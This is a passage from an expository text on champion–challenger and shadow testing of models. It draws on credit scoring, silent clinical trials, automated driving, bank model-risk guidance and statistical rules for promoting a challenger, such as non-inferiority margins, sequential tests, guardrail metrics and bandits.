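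This method can still favour the champion if the champion's own scores supply the probabilities. Suppose the champion gave the 100 disputed applicants a 30% chance of default. The candidate's estimated default rate would be 11.7%, and the lender would keep the champion. If only 10% of those applicants would really have defaulted, the candidate's true rate is 8.3%, and the lender has rejected the better model because the champion overestimated their risk.

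The alternative is to approve a random sample of refused applicants and wait. With 10,000 applicants in the same proportions, 1,000 would be in the disputed group, and the lender might approve 200 of them. If 70 default, the estimate of *q* is 35%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the candidate is clearly worse. The lender then has 70 bad loans, and 70 people have debts they couldn't repay. A champion–challenger test that lets the challenger decide a random share of applications also produces such outcomes, with similar kinds of harm to the lender and borrowers.

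Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these borrowers defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Selection, the explanation they give, can account for only part of this gap. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applicants and refused 18,047, so even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall rate would have been about 58%. The random sample must have differed in another way too, perhaps because the applications came from another period. Random approval is therefore most useful when the lender does it alongside its ordinary lending and among the same applicants.

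### Silent trials in medicine

Selective labels also occur in medicine. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who seem likely to have a disease, so the records seldom show which of the other patients had it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* notes that medical statisticians have studied this as *verification bias* since at least 1983.

A *silent trial* is a shadow deployment of a fixed model in a clinic, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. The "champion" that makes the actual decisions is often a doctor instead of an older model.

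Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Many cases clear up on their own, but some need surgery, and finding out which can involve years of scans and painful tests. The model predicted from an ultrasound image whether a child would need surgery. The team measured its performance by the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

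The model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 in a silent trial that ran from August to December 2020 and included 523 kidney observations from 150 patients. At the team's chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney, including the healthy ones.

The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61, a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the new images were PNG files, while the original ones were processed JPEGs. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped, raising the AUROC to 0.51. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. File format therefore accounted for most of the failure. The offline test couldn't have found this problem, because the test images had the same format as the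 training images.

The team retrained the model on both sets of data, then ran a second silent trial on 711 observations and measured an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92. The model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery, because the team had chosen a threshold that would miss few of the kidneys that did.

These trials have become more common. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running them in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced a review led by the university's researchers, says that practice varies widely. The researchers found no formal guidelines for silent trials. Some trials measured things of little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. A hospital told that a model "passed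 a silent trial" therefore needs to ask what the trial measured.

### What changes when clinicians see an alert

A silent trial protects patients, and it also keeps the model's predictions from affecting the outcomes used to evaluate it. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child later had surgery, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. During the trial, the predictions couldn't influence either. After release, a surgeon might operate because of a high score, and the operation would then count as evidence that the model had been right.

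A useful alert can make a model look less accurate once doctors act on it. Suppose a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, flags 100 patients in a silent trial, and 40 of them deteriorate. If doctors had seen the alerts and treated these patients early, preventing 25 of the 40 from getting worse, only 15 would have deteriorated. The share of alerts that seem correct would then have been 15% instead of 40%.

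Suppose the hospital tests a candidate in shadow beside this model. If the candidate flags the same 100 patients, it also appears to be right 15% of the time. If it misses the 25 patients whom treatment saved and flags only the other 75, it appears to be right in 15 of 75 cases, or 20%, so the worse candidate scores higher. When the champion's alerts already guide treatment, a shadow comparison can therefore be more misleading than a silent trial in a hospital that has no alerts.

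Even accurate labels wouldn't show how clinicians would respond to the model. If it detects 30 cases a month and doctors already suspect 25 of them, only 5 of its alerts can tell them something new. A nurse who has seen ten false alarms may ignore the next alert, an effect called *alert fatigue*. A doctor may abandon a correct diagnosis because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. *TRIAGE* argues that clinical usefulness depends on both a system's accuracy and whether it improves decisions without adding such harms.

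A silent trial can count the alerts a ward would receive and measure how long each takes to arrive. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that such a trial can't directly establish whether pathologists would have less work or report sooner. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that hospitals need an interventional study to find out whether alerts change what clinicians do and how patients fare. In an interventional study, at least some clinicians see the model's output.

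*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a recent case in Britain's National Health Service that began with a silent evaluation, in which the system ran in shadow mode on chest X-rays. The results helped the hospital configure the system and prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Hiding the output from radiologists prevented automation bias during the evaluation, but the evaluation therefore couldn't measure how strong that bias would be. Researchers running silent trials also need to decide what to do if a hidden prediction suggests that a patient is in danger.

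### Shadow mode on the road

In lending and medicine, the candidate receives a real case to judge, but in driving, each decision changes the situation the next decision must address. In 2015, Wachenfeld and Winner proposed a method for testing automated driving under these conditions, called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation. Wang (2021) developed it further in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*. A person or an existing automated system drives the real car while the candidate drives a virtual car in software. The virtual car receives the real car's sensor readings but cannot control the real steering, brakes or engine.

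Suppose the real car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, towards a pedestrian at the kerb. Its driver keeps going, while the candidate would brake at 3 metres per second squared. The distance between the real and virtual cars after *t* seconds is

½ × 3 × *t*²

or 1.5 metres after one second, 6 after two and 13.5 after three. The sensors still measure everything from the real car. Wang's system therefore recalculates the positions of other objects as they would appear from the virtual car. It also gives each virtual car a limited lifetime and starts new ones at intervals, which keeps the virtual car from drifting ever further from the real one.

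The recalculation corrects positions but can't change how other people behaved. If another car is following 12 metres behind the real one, after three seconds it will be in the same place as the virtual car, and the log will show a collision, even though the driver behind would probably have braked too. The recalculation can also miss a hazard. The pedestrian may have waited because the real car did not slow down, and might have stepped into the road in front of a braking one. A log in which the pedestrian stays on the kerb can't show whether the candidate would have coped with that.

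The method is still useful for finding situations that deserve attention. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, pick out such situations with an index of how critical they are, and suggest running the system in customers' cars to collect more. Their two simulated cases and one real case show that the approach can work, but are too few to estimate how many dangerous situations it would miss.

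Tesla uses the term "shadow mode" for a similar practice, in which new driving software runs in customers' cars without controlling them. The company can log what the software would have done and collect cases in which it differs from the driver. If the software predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, the next few seconds of the recording usually show whether it was right. But if the software would have swerved and the driver did not, the recording doesn't show what would have happened had the car swerved.

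Engineers can use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the candidate model had been driving. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes a system that replays recorded traffic until the automated car's behaviour differs significantly from that of the human driver in the recording. The system then replaces the recorded road users with software models that can react to the car. For example, a driver behind it can brake, or a pedestrian can step out.

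The result now depends on how well the simulated people imitate real ones. If simulated drivers always give way, an aggressive candidate will look safe. Engineers can vary the drivers' behaviour and may find that the candidate crashes in 2 of 100 versions of a scene, but this doesn't mean the risk of a crash is 2% unless real drivers behave in those hundred ways equally often. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation itself needs validation. Wagner, Groh and colleagues argue that nobody can validate such simulations as a whole, and propose a method for checking their use in particular scenarios. A simulated crash is a good reason to investigate a candidate further, but the absence of crashes is weaker evidence that the candidate is safe, because the simulated people may be too predictable.

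### Inputs that change after release

In all these examples, the candidate receives the inputs that arrive while the champion is in use. After release, the inputs may change because people respond to the new model. Suppose a programming assistant succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and users have learned to give it nine easy tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 85%. The candidate succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, so in shadow it would score 91.5%. Once users discover that it can handle harder work, half of the tasks they send may be hard, which would lower its overall rate to 77.5%. The candidate is better at both kinds of task, yet a manager who looks only at the overall rate will think the update has failed.

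A new fraud model may detect this month's tricks in shadow, but criminals have no reason to change them while the champion lets the payments through. Once the new model starts blocking those payments, criminals will look for others that it accepts.

A model's decisions also shape the data that later models learn from. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of lending. In each round, the lender used a scorecard to approve applicants, observed whether they repaid, and retrained the scorecard on these borrowers for the next round. The applicants always came from the same population. The accepted applicants never had values between −3 and 1 on one characteristic, although the most common values in the population lay in that range. More lending of this kind would add data without filling the gap. A shadow candidate trained on these borrowers has the same gap, and because the champion keeps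 refusing applicants in that range, nobody can tell from the shadow log what the candidate has failed to learn.

With language models, the inputs can begin to diverge at the second message of a conversation. Suppose a user asks how to combine two spreadsheets. The champion gives instructions for Excel, while the candidate would first ask which program the user has. The user then writes that the third step didn't work. A shadow system normally sends the candidate this message along with the earlier conversation, including the champion's instructions. The candidate then has to repair an answer it would not have given, and nobody learns whether its question would have saved time or annoyed the user. By the tenth message, the conversation may be different from the one the candidate would have had. If the candidate never has to continue from its own earlier answers, testers can miss a small misunderstanding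 that grows over many replies, or a habit of agreeing with whatever the user says.

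## Champion–challenger testing in marketing and banking

A company can learn how customers respond to a new model's decisions by letting the model make some of them. Marketers and lenders ran such tests long before most of them used machine learning, often with policies rather than models as the champion and challenger.

### From direct mail to credit accounts

A business that sells by post usually has an established mailing, which marketers call the *control*. A new letter has to beat the control on part of the address list before the business sends it to everyone.

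*Direct Marketing* (Lund, 2000), an article for the Society of Actuaries, tabulates the replies to four versions of a mailing, each sent to about 1,500 people on each of three lists. The best version drew 70 replies from roughly 4,500 letters (1.56%), and the worst drew 41 (0.91%). The second-best drew 67 and did better than the best on one of the lists. These figures are a good reason to drop the worst version, but not to prefer the best to the second-best.

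Such tests need large mailings because response rates are low. Canada Post advises businesses to send 80% of a mailing in its proven form, use the other 20% for the test, and collect at least 250 responses. *Act Now Triple Your Direct Marketing Effectiveness*, by the consultancy Bain, puts response rates in direct marketing at usually less than 5% and often less than 0.5%. At 0.5%, a business needs to send 50,000 letters to get 250 replies. Bain objects that champion–challenger tests can compare only a few offers at a time, and recommends experiments that vary much more at once.

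Lenders adopted the method for existing customers. *Behavioural scoring* uses a customer's recent conduct, such as missed payments and cash advances, to predict whether they will default. *Time will tell*, by Thomas, Ho and Scherer, traces behavioural scoring to a system that the company Fair Isaac introduced for the retailer Montgomery Ward in the late 1960s. To decide what to do about a customer who is two months behind, a lender needs a *strategy* as well as a score. A strategy is a set of rules that turns scores into actions such as raising a credit limit, sending a letter or telephoning.

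Thomas and colleagues describe how lenders can test strategies for collecting overdue debts. The lender randomly assigns most customers to the existing policy and a much smaller group to the new one, and runs both until it is clear which is more successful. It compares results within each score band, because a firm telephone call might work on risky customers but only annoy reliable ones who forgot a payment.

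Fair Isaac, now called FICO, built champion–challenger testing into software. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* dates its TRIAD system to the mid-1980s and calls such products *adaptive control systems*. Engineers use the term for controllers that adjust themselves according to measured results, though at a bank, staff often read the reports and make the adjustments. CU Times' *Navy Federal Depends on TRIAD to Help Automate Human Decisions* (2007) quotes a company director's estimate that TRIAD covered about 65% of the world's credit card accounts. That figure includes all accounts on the system, whether or not they were in experiments.

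In FICO's *Adaptive Control*, the champion is the whole current approach to a decision, including its business rules as well as its models. A challenger might therefore use the same model with a different cutoff, in which case its success would not be evidence about the model. FICO also says each challenger should differ from the champion in a defined and measurable way. If a lender changes the model and the cutoff together and profits rise, it can't tell which change helped. Because the full effect of a decision may take months or years to appear, FICO recommends running several challengers at once rather than one after another.

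The champion can also be a group of people. *Managing Consumer Credit Delinquency in the US Economy* describes PAYMENT, a system GE Capital used to allocate debt collectors' time in a credit card business with over $12 billion outstanding. According to Drexel LeBow, Drexel University's business school, collection managers tried to beat it. They handled some accounts as they saw fit, while PAYMENT chose between a recorded message, a live call and no action for others. After a few months, PAYMENT had recovered 7% more debt than the managers, and its advantage was about 9% when GE Capital included the savings from contacting fewer customers. These figures would be misleading if the managers happened to get debtors who were harder to collect from.

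### A test of higher overdraft limits

*Implementing a competing limit increase challenger strategy to a retail-banking segment* (Nolan, 2008) describes in unusual detail a test at a South African bank. The bank reviewed the overdraft limits on its cheque accounts once a year and set them cautiously. The challenger gave higher limits to customers of low to medium risk who seemed likely to use them. The behavioural score stayed the same, so the test compared strategies rather than models.

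Nolan selected about 6,000 customers at random from the chosen segment and left the rest on the champion. The bank wrote to 5,000 of the selected customers to say their limit would rise unless they phoned to refuse, and 88% received the increase. The marketing department worried about losing the penalty fees customers paid for exceeding their old limits, so the bank offered the other 1,000 the increase by phone for a fee of 100 rand. Its call centre reached 476 people, of whom 323 (68%) accepted. The two rates are hard to compare because only the second group had to agree to the increase to receive it.

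The bank then tracked both strategies every month from June 2003 to January 2004. The share of accounts in the "bad" category averaged about half a percentage point lower under the challenger. Customers under the challenger also borrowed more and paid more interest, and fee income was about 30 rand a month higher per account. Nolan recommended extending the challenger to the rest of the segment.

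The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it looks. Nolan writes that three to six months of data give early indications of whether a strategy is working and that twelve months prove it, but the published comparison covers only eight months. Customers in financial trouble can use a higher limit to keep up payments for a while, which may delay some defaults. A higher limit is also harder to exceed, which by itself reduces the number of accounts over their limits. Random selection keeps the groups comparable only if the challenger's figures include customers who declined the increase, because those who accept more credit may differ from those who decline it.

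The design limited what the bank could lose. The increases totalled about 22 million rand. If every customer had borrowed the full increase and repaid none of it, the bank would have lost that sum plus interest. Nolan kept the sample small to limit this possible loss. Hudson, writing about car loans, also describes a small, closely monitored test as a way to avoid excessive losses if the new strategy fails.

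### Contenders and benchmarks

Banks also use "challenger" for a *benchmark* model, which nobody intends to promote and which serves as an independent check on the main model. Analysts run both, compare the estimates and investigate any large difference, while the main model remains in use. In Nolan's test, by contrast, the challenger would take over if it won.

A contender should perform better than the champion, but a benchmark can be less accurate and still be useful, provided that it makes different mistakes. A benchmark can also be more accurate than the champion but have no prospect of promotion. Some models for pricing securities, for example, are more accurate than the one a bank uses but are too slow to run every day, so the bank runs them occasionally to check the faster model.

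Suppose a bank's main model forecasts losses of 1% on its mortgages in a recession, and a benchmark forecasts 3%. The difference gives analysts a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show which model is wrong. They may find that the main model was trained on data from years when house prices only rose. If the benchmark had been trained on the same data, both might have forecast 1%, and the agreement would have reassured the bank even though neither model had any data on falling prices.

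Software can blur the distinction further. SAS's *Champion and Challenger Performance Reports*, part of the manual for a model-management product, explains how to score both models on the same data and chart their accuracy over time. The challenger may well be a contender, but it has not decided any cases. A report on a loan model therefore lacks outcomes for applicants the lender refused, which is the gap described earlier.

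### What bank supervisors have asked for

Both kinds of comparison appear in SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted the text as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

For challengers, the agencies recommended *parallel outcomes analysis*, in which a bank that has adjusted a model tests the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted version against actual outcomes. Suppose a bank has 10,000 outstanding loans. The original model forecasts 300 defaults in the coming year and the adjusted one forecasts 420. If 400 borrowers default, the adjusted model was closer. Because the bank had already made these loans, it learns the outcome of every one. The comparison is fair if the bank doesn't act on either forecast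 in the meantime. According to the guidance, an adjusted model that doesn't outperform the original probably needs more changes, or a complete redesign, before it replaces the original.

The agencies treated benchmarking separately, as part of monitoring a model in use. A discrepancy between the model and the benchmark should lead to an investigation but doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction. A close match counts in the model's favour, but the agencies told banks to interpret it cautiously to avoid "a false degree of comfort". They also wanted "effective challenge" of models, meaning criticism by people with the independence, knowledge and authority to get a model changed, rather than comparison with a challenger model.

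Benchmarks matter most when there are few outcomes to test a model against, as when large banks estimate how much they would lose in a severe recession. In guidance from 2013, the Federal Reserve suggested that banks could gain "greater comfort" about their main estimates by comparing them with those of challenger models, because one approach might make up for another's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve (2015) used stronger wording in SR 15-18, a letter for large and complex firms. It told them to use "benchmark or challenger models" to assess or supplement their main models for all material portfolios, as quoted in *Life Cycle of a Model*, a presentation by a U.S. Bank executive (Szwejbka). The letter uses the two terms almost interchangeably, and neither refers to a candidate to replace the main model. In 2021, the Federal Reserve narrowed the letter's scope to bank holding companies in Category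 I of its rules.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text still describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, including by back-testing, but more briefly. It mentions benchmarking against other models in a single clause, as one way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. It omits the passage on parallel outcomes analysis and the explicit statement that banks should validate material changes to a model. The timing of validation now depends on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes.

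SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank of that size may well keep testing old and new versions side by side, but it would now do so by choice or under its own policies.

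The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, saying that these systems are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers a fraud score from an ordinary machine learning model but not a chatbot built on a language model, which the agencies expect a bank to cover in its own risk management. In the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future".

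In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that supervisors had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners could use tools they already had. The OCC (2026) has also published a framework for examiners on "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for AI. It covers agents as well as uses such as credit decisions and customer service, and has sections on testing, performance monitoring and extending model risk management.

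In its 2023 statement SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, included benchmarking and parallel outcomes analysis among the tests for monitoring models. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23, which covers AI and machine learning, in 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027.

### Using the method for other AI systems

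Much of the lenders' design works for any AI system that serves many people. Suppose a company wants to update the assistant that answers its customers' complaints. It can name the current version champion, write down how the challenger differs, assign a random 5% of customers to the challenger, and count how many in each group have to complain again within a month. The company must also decide beforehand how large a sample it needs and what result would justify promoting the challenger.

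The choice of outcome is harder outside banking. Nolan could combine the effects of a strategy in one sum:

contribution = net interest + fees − provisions − write-offs − operating costs

Provisions are money set aside for expected losses, and write-offs are debts the bank has given up on. If a challenger earns 30 rand more per account in fees and costs 10 rand more in write-offs, with everything else equal, the bank is 20 rand better off per account. There is no agreed way for the company with the assistant to weigh, for example, settling 2% more complaints against revealing a customer's address to a stranger once in 100,000 conversations. The bank's formula also includes only the bank's own gains and losses. In Nolan's test, extra interest counted in the challenger's favour, although it was a cost to the customers who paid it.

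The company also can't cap its losses as a lender can. A lender knows the most it can lose on each account before the test begins. A small test reduces the number of bad answers a faulty assistant gives, but it doesn't limit the harm any one of them can do. An agent with permission to change a company's database could delete the database in its first hour, even if it handled only a small share of the work.

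Lenders can also wait longer for results than developers of language models can. A credit strategy may stay in use for years, so a twelve-month test is worthwhile, but a developer may have replaced both versions of a model by then. Developers therefore tend to rely on measures that are available within days, such as users' ratings. These can mislead in the same way as the early months of an overdraft test, when a customer who is borrowing more and still paying looks like a success but may later default.

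## Rules for promoting a challenger

A *promotion rule* records, before the test begins, what result would justify replacing the champion. Without one, someone can search the results afterwards for whichever measure favours the challenger.

Suppose the challenger to the complaints assistant costs half as much to run as the champion. Under the champion, 2.0% of customers have to complain again within a month. The company might write the following rule:

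| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of customers who complain again within 30 days |
| Margin | At most 0.3 percentage points worse than the champion |
| Guardrail metrics | Wrong refunds, waiting time and requests for a human, each with its own margin |
| Error rates | A 5% chance of promoting a challenger that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of promoting one that is equally good |
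| Duration | Three whole weeks of new cases, then 30 days' wait for repeat complaints |
| Who decides | A manager outside the team that built the challenger |
| Rollback | Automatic if requests fail twice as often as under the champion; by the engineer on duty if a customer sees another customer's details |

A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not worsen by more than a set amount, however much the main measure improves. The company needs guardrails because a change that helps with one task can harm another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, firmer instructions about output format helped two models extract data, but adding generic rules to one model's prompt reduced its passes from 26 out of 30 to 9 on a test of answering from cited sources.

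### Superiority, non-inferiority and "no harm detected"

Let *d* be the challenger's bad-outcome rate minus the champion's, so a positive *d* means the challenger is worse. A test produces an estimate of *d* with some uncertainty. For a one-sided error rate of 5%, the upper limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and the lower limit is the estimate minus the same amount. Companies use three kinds of rule:

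- Superiority: promote if the upper limit is below zero.
- Non-inferiority: promote if the upper limit is below the margin.
- No harm detected: promote unless the lower limit is above zero.

Non-inferiority testing is common in medicine. Researchers use it for treatments that they don't expect to work better than the standard one but that are cheaper, less toxic or easier to give (Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues, 2023, *artbin*). A cheaper AI model is a similar case. One trial compared a shorter treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis with the standard one and allowed a success rate up to 10 percentage points lower. The shorter treatment was only about 1% less effective and passed.

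The table below shows the largest number of bad outcomes a challenger can have and still be promoted, in a small test and a large one. In both tests, exactly 2.0% of the champion's cases end badly.

| Rule | 2,000 cases per model (champion: 40 bad) | 27,000 cases per model (champion: 540 bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | 26 | 487 |
| Non-inferiority, margin 0.3 points | 32 | 566 |
| No harm detected | 55 | 594 |

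In the small test, the estimate is so uncertain that a challenger passes the non-inferiority rule only if it looks clearly better than the champion. Under the "no harm detected" rule, a challenger with a measured rate of 2.75% passes. If the challenger's true rate is 2.3%, which is worse by the full margin, the company would promote it under "no harm detected" about 22% of the time after the large test and 84% of the time after the small one. Under non-inferiority, the chance is about 5% after either test. A team can therefore improve its challenger's chance of promotion under "no harm detected" by testing few cases or choosing a noisy measure.

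Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) acknowledge in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that failing to detect harm is not evidence that there is none. Their employer, the music service Spotify, still accepts a failure to detect harm as sufficient for some measures, because this weaker standard doesn't require anyone to choose a margin. Spotify also checks its guardrails for deterioration, since a very large test can show that a change is both within the margin and definitely worse. For example, with 270,000 cases per model, a challenger with a measured rate of 2.15% would pass the non-inferiority test even though the data clearly showed it was worse than the champion. Such a result is a reason to reconsider whether the margin is too generous.

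### How many cases the test needs

Only one model's answer reaches each customer, so the company has to compare two separate groups and can't use the paired McNemar's test. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a formula for groups of unequal size. Adapted to a non-inferiority test of two equally good models, it is

*n* = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + 1/*r*) / *m*²

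Here *n* is the number of cases the challenger must handle, *p* is the bad-outcome rate, *m* is the margin and *r* is the number of champion cases for each challenger case. The two *z* values come from the normal distribution: 1.645 for a one-sided error of 5% and 0.842 for a power of 80%. Power is the chance that the test accepts a challenger that really is as good as the champion. With equal groups, *r* is 1:

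*n* = 2.487² × 0.02 × 0.98 × 2 / 0.003² ≈ 27,000

Each model therefore needs about 27,000 cases. If the challenger receives only 10% of traffic, *r* is 9, and the test needs about 15,000 cases on the challenger and 135,000 on the champion. This split exposes 12,000 fewer customers to the challenger but needs nearly three times as many cases in total. Reducing the challenger's share to 1% would only lower the number of cases it needs to about 13,600, because its own results still have to be precise enough.

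The formula is an approximation. For a trial with an expected success rate of 90% and a margin of 5 points, it gives 445 people per group, while Marley-Zagar and colleagues' software gives 457. The assumption that the models are equally good affects the sample size much more. *Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority trials, notes that the required sample shrinks considerably if the new treatment is slightly better. The equal-group test would need only about 15,000 cases per model if the challenger's true rate were 1.9%, but about 62,000 if it were 2.1%, which is still well inside the margin.

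If the company receives 10,000 complaints a day and gives the challenger 10% of them, it can collect 15,000 cases in 15 days. Running the test for three whole weeks gives each day of the week equal weight. A wider margin would shorten the test, but even 0.3 points could mean that 30 more customers a day have to complain twice. Such losses can add up over a series of updates.

### Looking at the results early

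The error rates in these calculations hold only if the team analyses the data once. If it checks every morning and stops as soon as the result is significant, each check increases the chance of a false positive.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how developers at Netflix kept repeating statistical tests designed to be used once. The paper simulates 100 comparisons between two identical versions of a program, with a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% error rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. In a canary release, a false alarm delays a harmless update. A team that tests a challenger repeatedly and stops at the first sign of improvement risks promoting one that is no better than the champion.

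A *sequential test* keeps its error rate no matter how often someone checks the results. Lindon and colleagues' test draws a band around the measured distribution for each version of the software, wide enough that, with high probability, the true distributions stay inside their bands for the whole test. If the bands separate at any point, the versions differ. Comparing whole distributions can reveal, for example, that a few users now wait much longer for a video to start, even if the average wait is the same.

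In one real canary release, this test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on some devices. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The test can also stop once the bands are narrow enough to show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chose, which makes it a kind of non-inferiority test.

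Being able to check the results at any time requires a wider band. After 10,000 observations, Lindon and colleagues' formulas give a 95% band of about ±2.8 percentage points, compared with ±1.4 for a single analysis. Matching the single analysis's precision would take roughly four times as much data. The method is therefore better for detecting large faults that show up immediately than a 0.3-point difference in complaints that takes a month to appear.

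A team that needs only a few early looks can plan them instead. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) describes several methods. For a two-sided test with five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, Pocock's method requires a difference of about 2.41 standard errors at every look, rather than the 1.96 for a single test. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires 4.56 at the first look and only 2.04 at the last. This method makes early stopping rare but leaves the final analysis almost as sensitive as a single test.

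### Choosing the best of many challengers

Testing many challengers also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose a team tests ten challengers that are all exactly as good as the champion, each on 27,000 cases and against its own group of 27,000 champion cases. The probability that at least one passes a superiority test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. On average, the challenger with the best result will appear to reduce the rate of bad outcomes by about 0.19 percentage points.

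A winning challenger's measured gain tends to be too large, even when the challenger is better. If its true gain is 0.1 points, a test of this size will pass it only if the measured gain is at least about 0.2 points, twice the true gain. If the company adds up the gains from a year of successful tests, it will probably expect more improvement than it sees.

The remedy for an inflated first-round gain is to retest the winner against the champion on new cases and estimate the gain from those cases alone. The team shouldn't use the inflated gain to choose the size of the retest. Confirming a gain of 0.2 points with 80% power would take about 58,000 cases per model, while confirming 0.1 points would take about 236,000. The team can also use a stricter significance threshold in the first round, such as 0.5% for each of ten challengers, to keep the total chance of a false winner below 5%.

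### When every guardrail must pass

Schultzberg and colleagues show that the stricter thresholds statisticians often recommend for experiments with many measures are right for measures of success but unnecessary for guardrails. If improvement on any one of five success measures is enough for promotion, a challenger that improves none of them has five chances to pass, so each test should use a 1% error rate instead of 5%. But a challenger has to pass every guardrail. If it is worse by the full margin on one, it has a 5% chance of passing that test, and adding other guardrails can't increase its chance of promotion.

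More guardrails do make it harder for a good challenger to pass. Suppose there are ten independent guardrails, and a challenger that leaves all of them unchanged has an 80% chance of passing each. Its chance of passing all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

The company would therefore reject it almost nine times out of ten. Schultzberg and colleagues' solution is to give each test more power. If the company accepts a probability β of wrongly rejecting a good challenger, each test in a rule with *G* guardrails and at least one success measure should have a power of

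1 − β / (*G* + 1)

With ten guardrails and β at 20%, each test needs about 98% power. In the complaints example, that would raise the required sample from 27,000 to about 61,000 cases per model.

Schultzberg and colleagues also simulated Spotify's full rule with five success measures and five guardrails. The rule was meant to accept at least 80% of changes that improved every success measure and harmed no guardrail. Without corrections, it accepted 26% of these changes when the measures were independent and 62% when the measures were almost perfectly correlated. With corrections, it accepted 86% and 95%, respectively.

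According to Schultzberg and colleagues, experimenters hesitate to include guardrails that would require too many cases. If decision-makers then consult those measures informally, the measures still affect the decision, but nobody knows the error rate. It is safer to choose a few guardrails that matter and collect enough data for them.

### Moving traffic to the apparent winner

All these calculations assume that each model's share of traffic stays fixed. A *bandit* method changes the shares as results arrive. It is named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") because the problem resembles a gambler's choice between machines with unknown payouts. In Thompson sampling, one common version, each model's share equals the current probability that it is the best. If the results so far give the challenger an 80% chance of being better, it receives 80% of the next requests.

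Sending more customers to the better-rated model during the experiment reduces the number who get the worse one. This suits choices such as which headline to display, where results arrive within minutes and mistakes do little harm. But it can leave too little evidence about rare events. Suppose the challenger has a fault that harms one customer in 20,000, and the experiment covers 100,000 customers. If each model serves half of them, there is a 92% chance that the fault will occur at least once. If poor early ratings reduce the challenger's total to 5,000 customers, the chance is only 22%. The fault could then go unnoticed and remain in a later version that gets better ratings.

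If the challenger's early ratings are good, a bandit may send it 95,000 customers and leave the champion with 5,000. The fault will almost certainly occur, but most customers will have been exposed to it by then, and 5,000 cases will be too few to show whether the champion has the same problem. The ratings used to direct traffic may not reflect the harm at all. For much rarer harms, neither a bandit nor a fixed split will provide enough cases.

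Changing how traffic is split can also make two identical models look different. Suppose there are 10,000 cases each day, and 1% end badly on Friday and 3% on Saturday, whichever model handles them. The models share the traffic equally on Friday, and the challenger receives 90% of it on Saturday. Over the two days, 2.3% of the challenger's cases end badly, compared with 1.3% of the champion's.

| | Champion | Challenger |
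|---|---|---|
| **Friday** | 50 bad of 5,000 | 50 bad of 5,000 |
| **Saturday** | 30 bad of 1,000 | 270 bad of 9,000 |
| **Total** | 80 of 6,000 (1.3%) | 320 of 14,000 (2.3%) |

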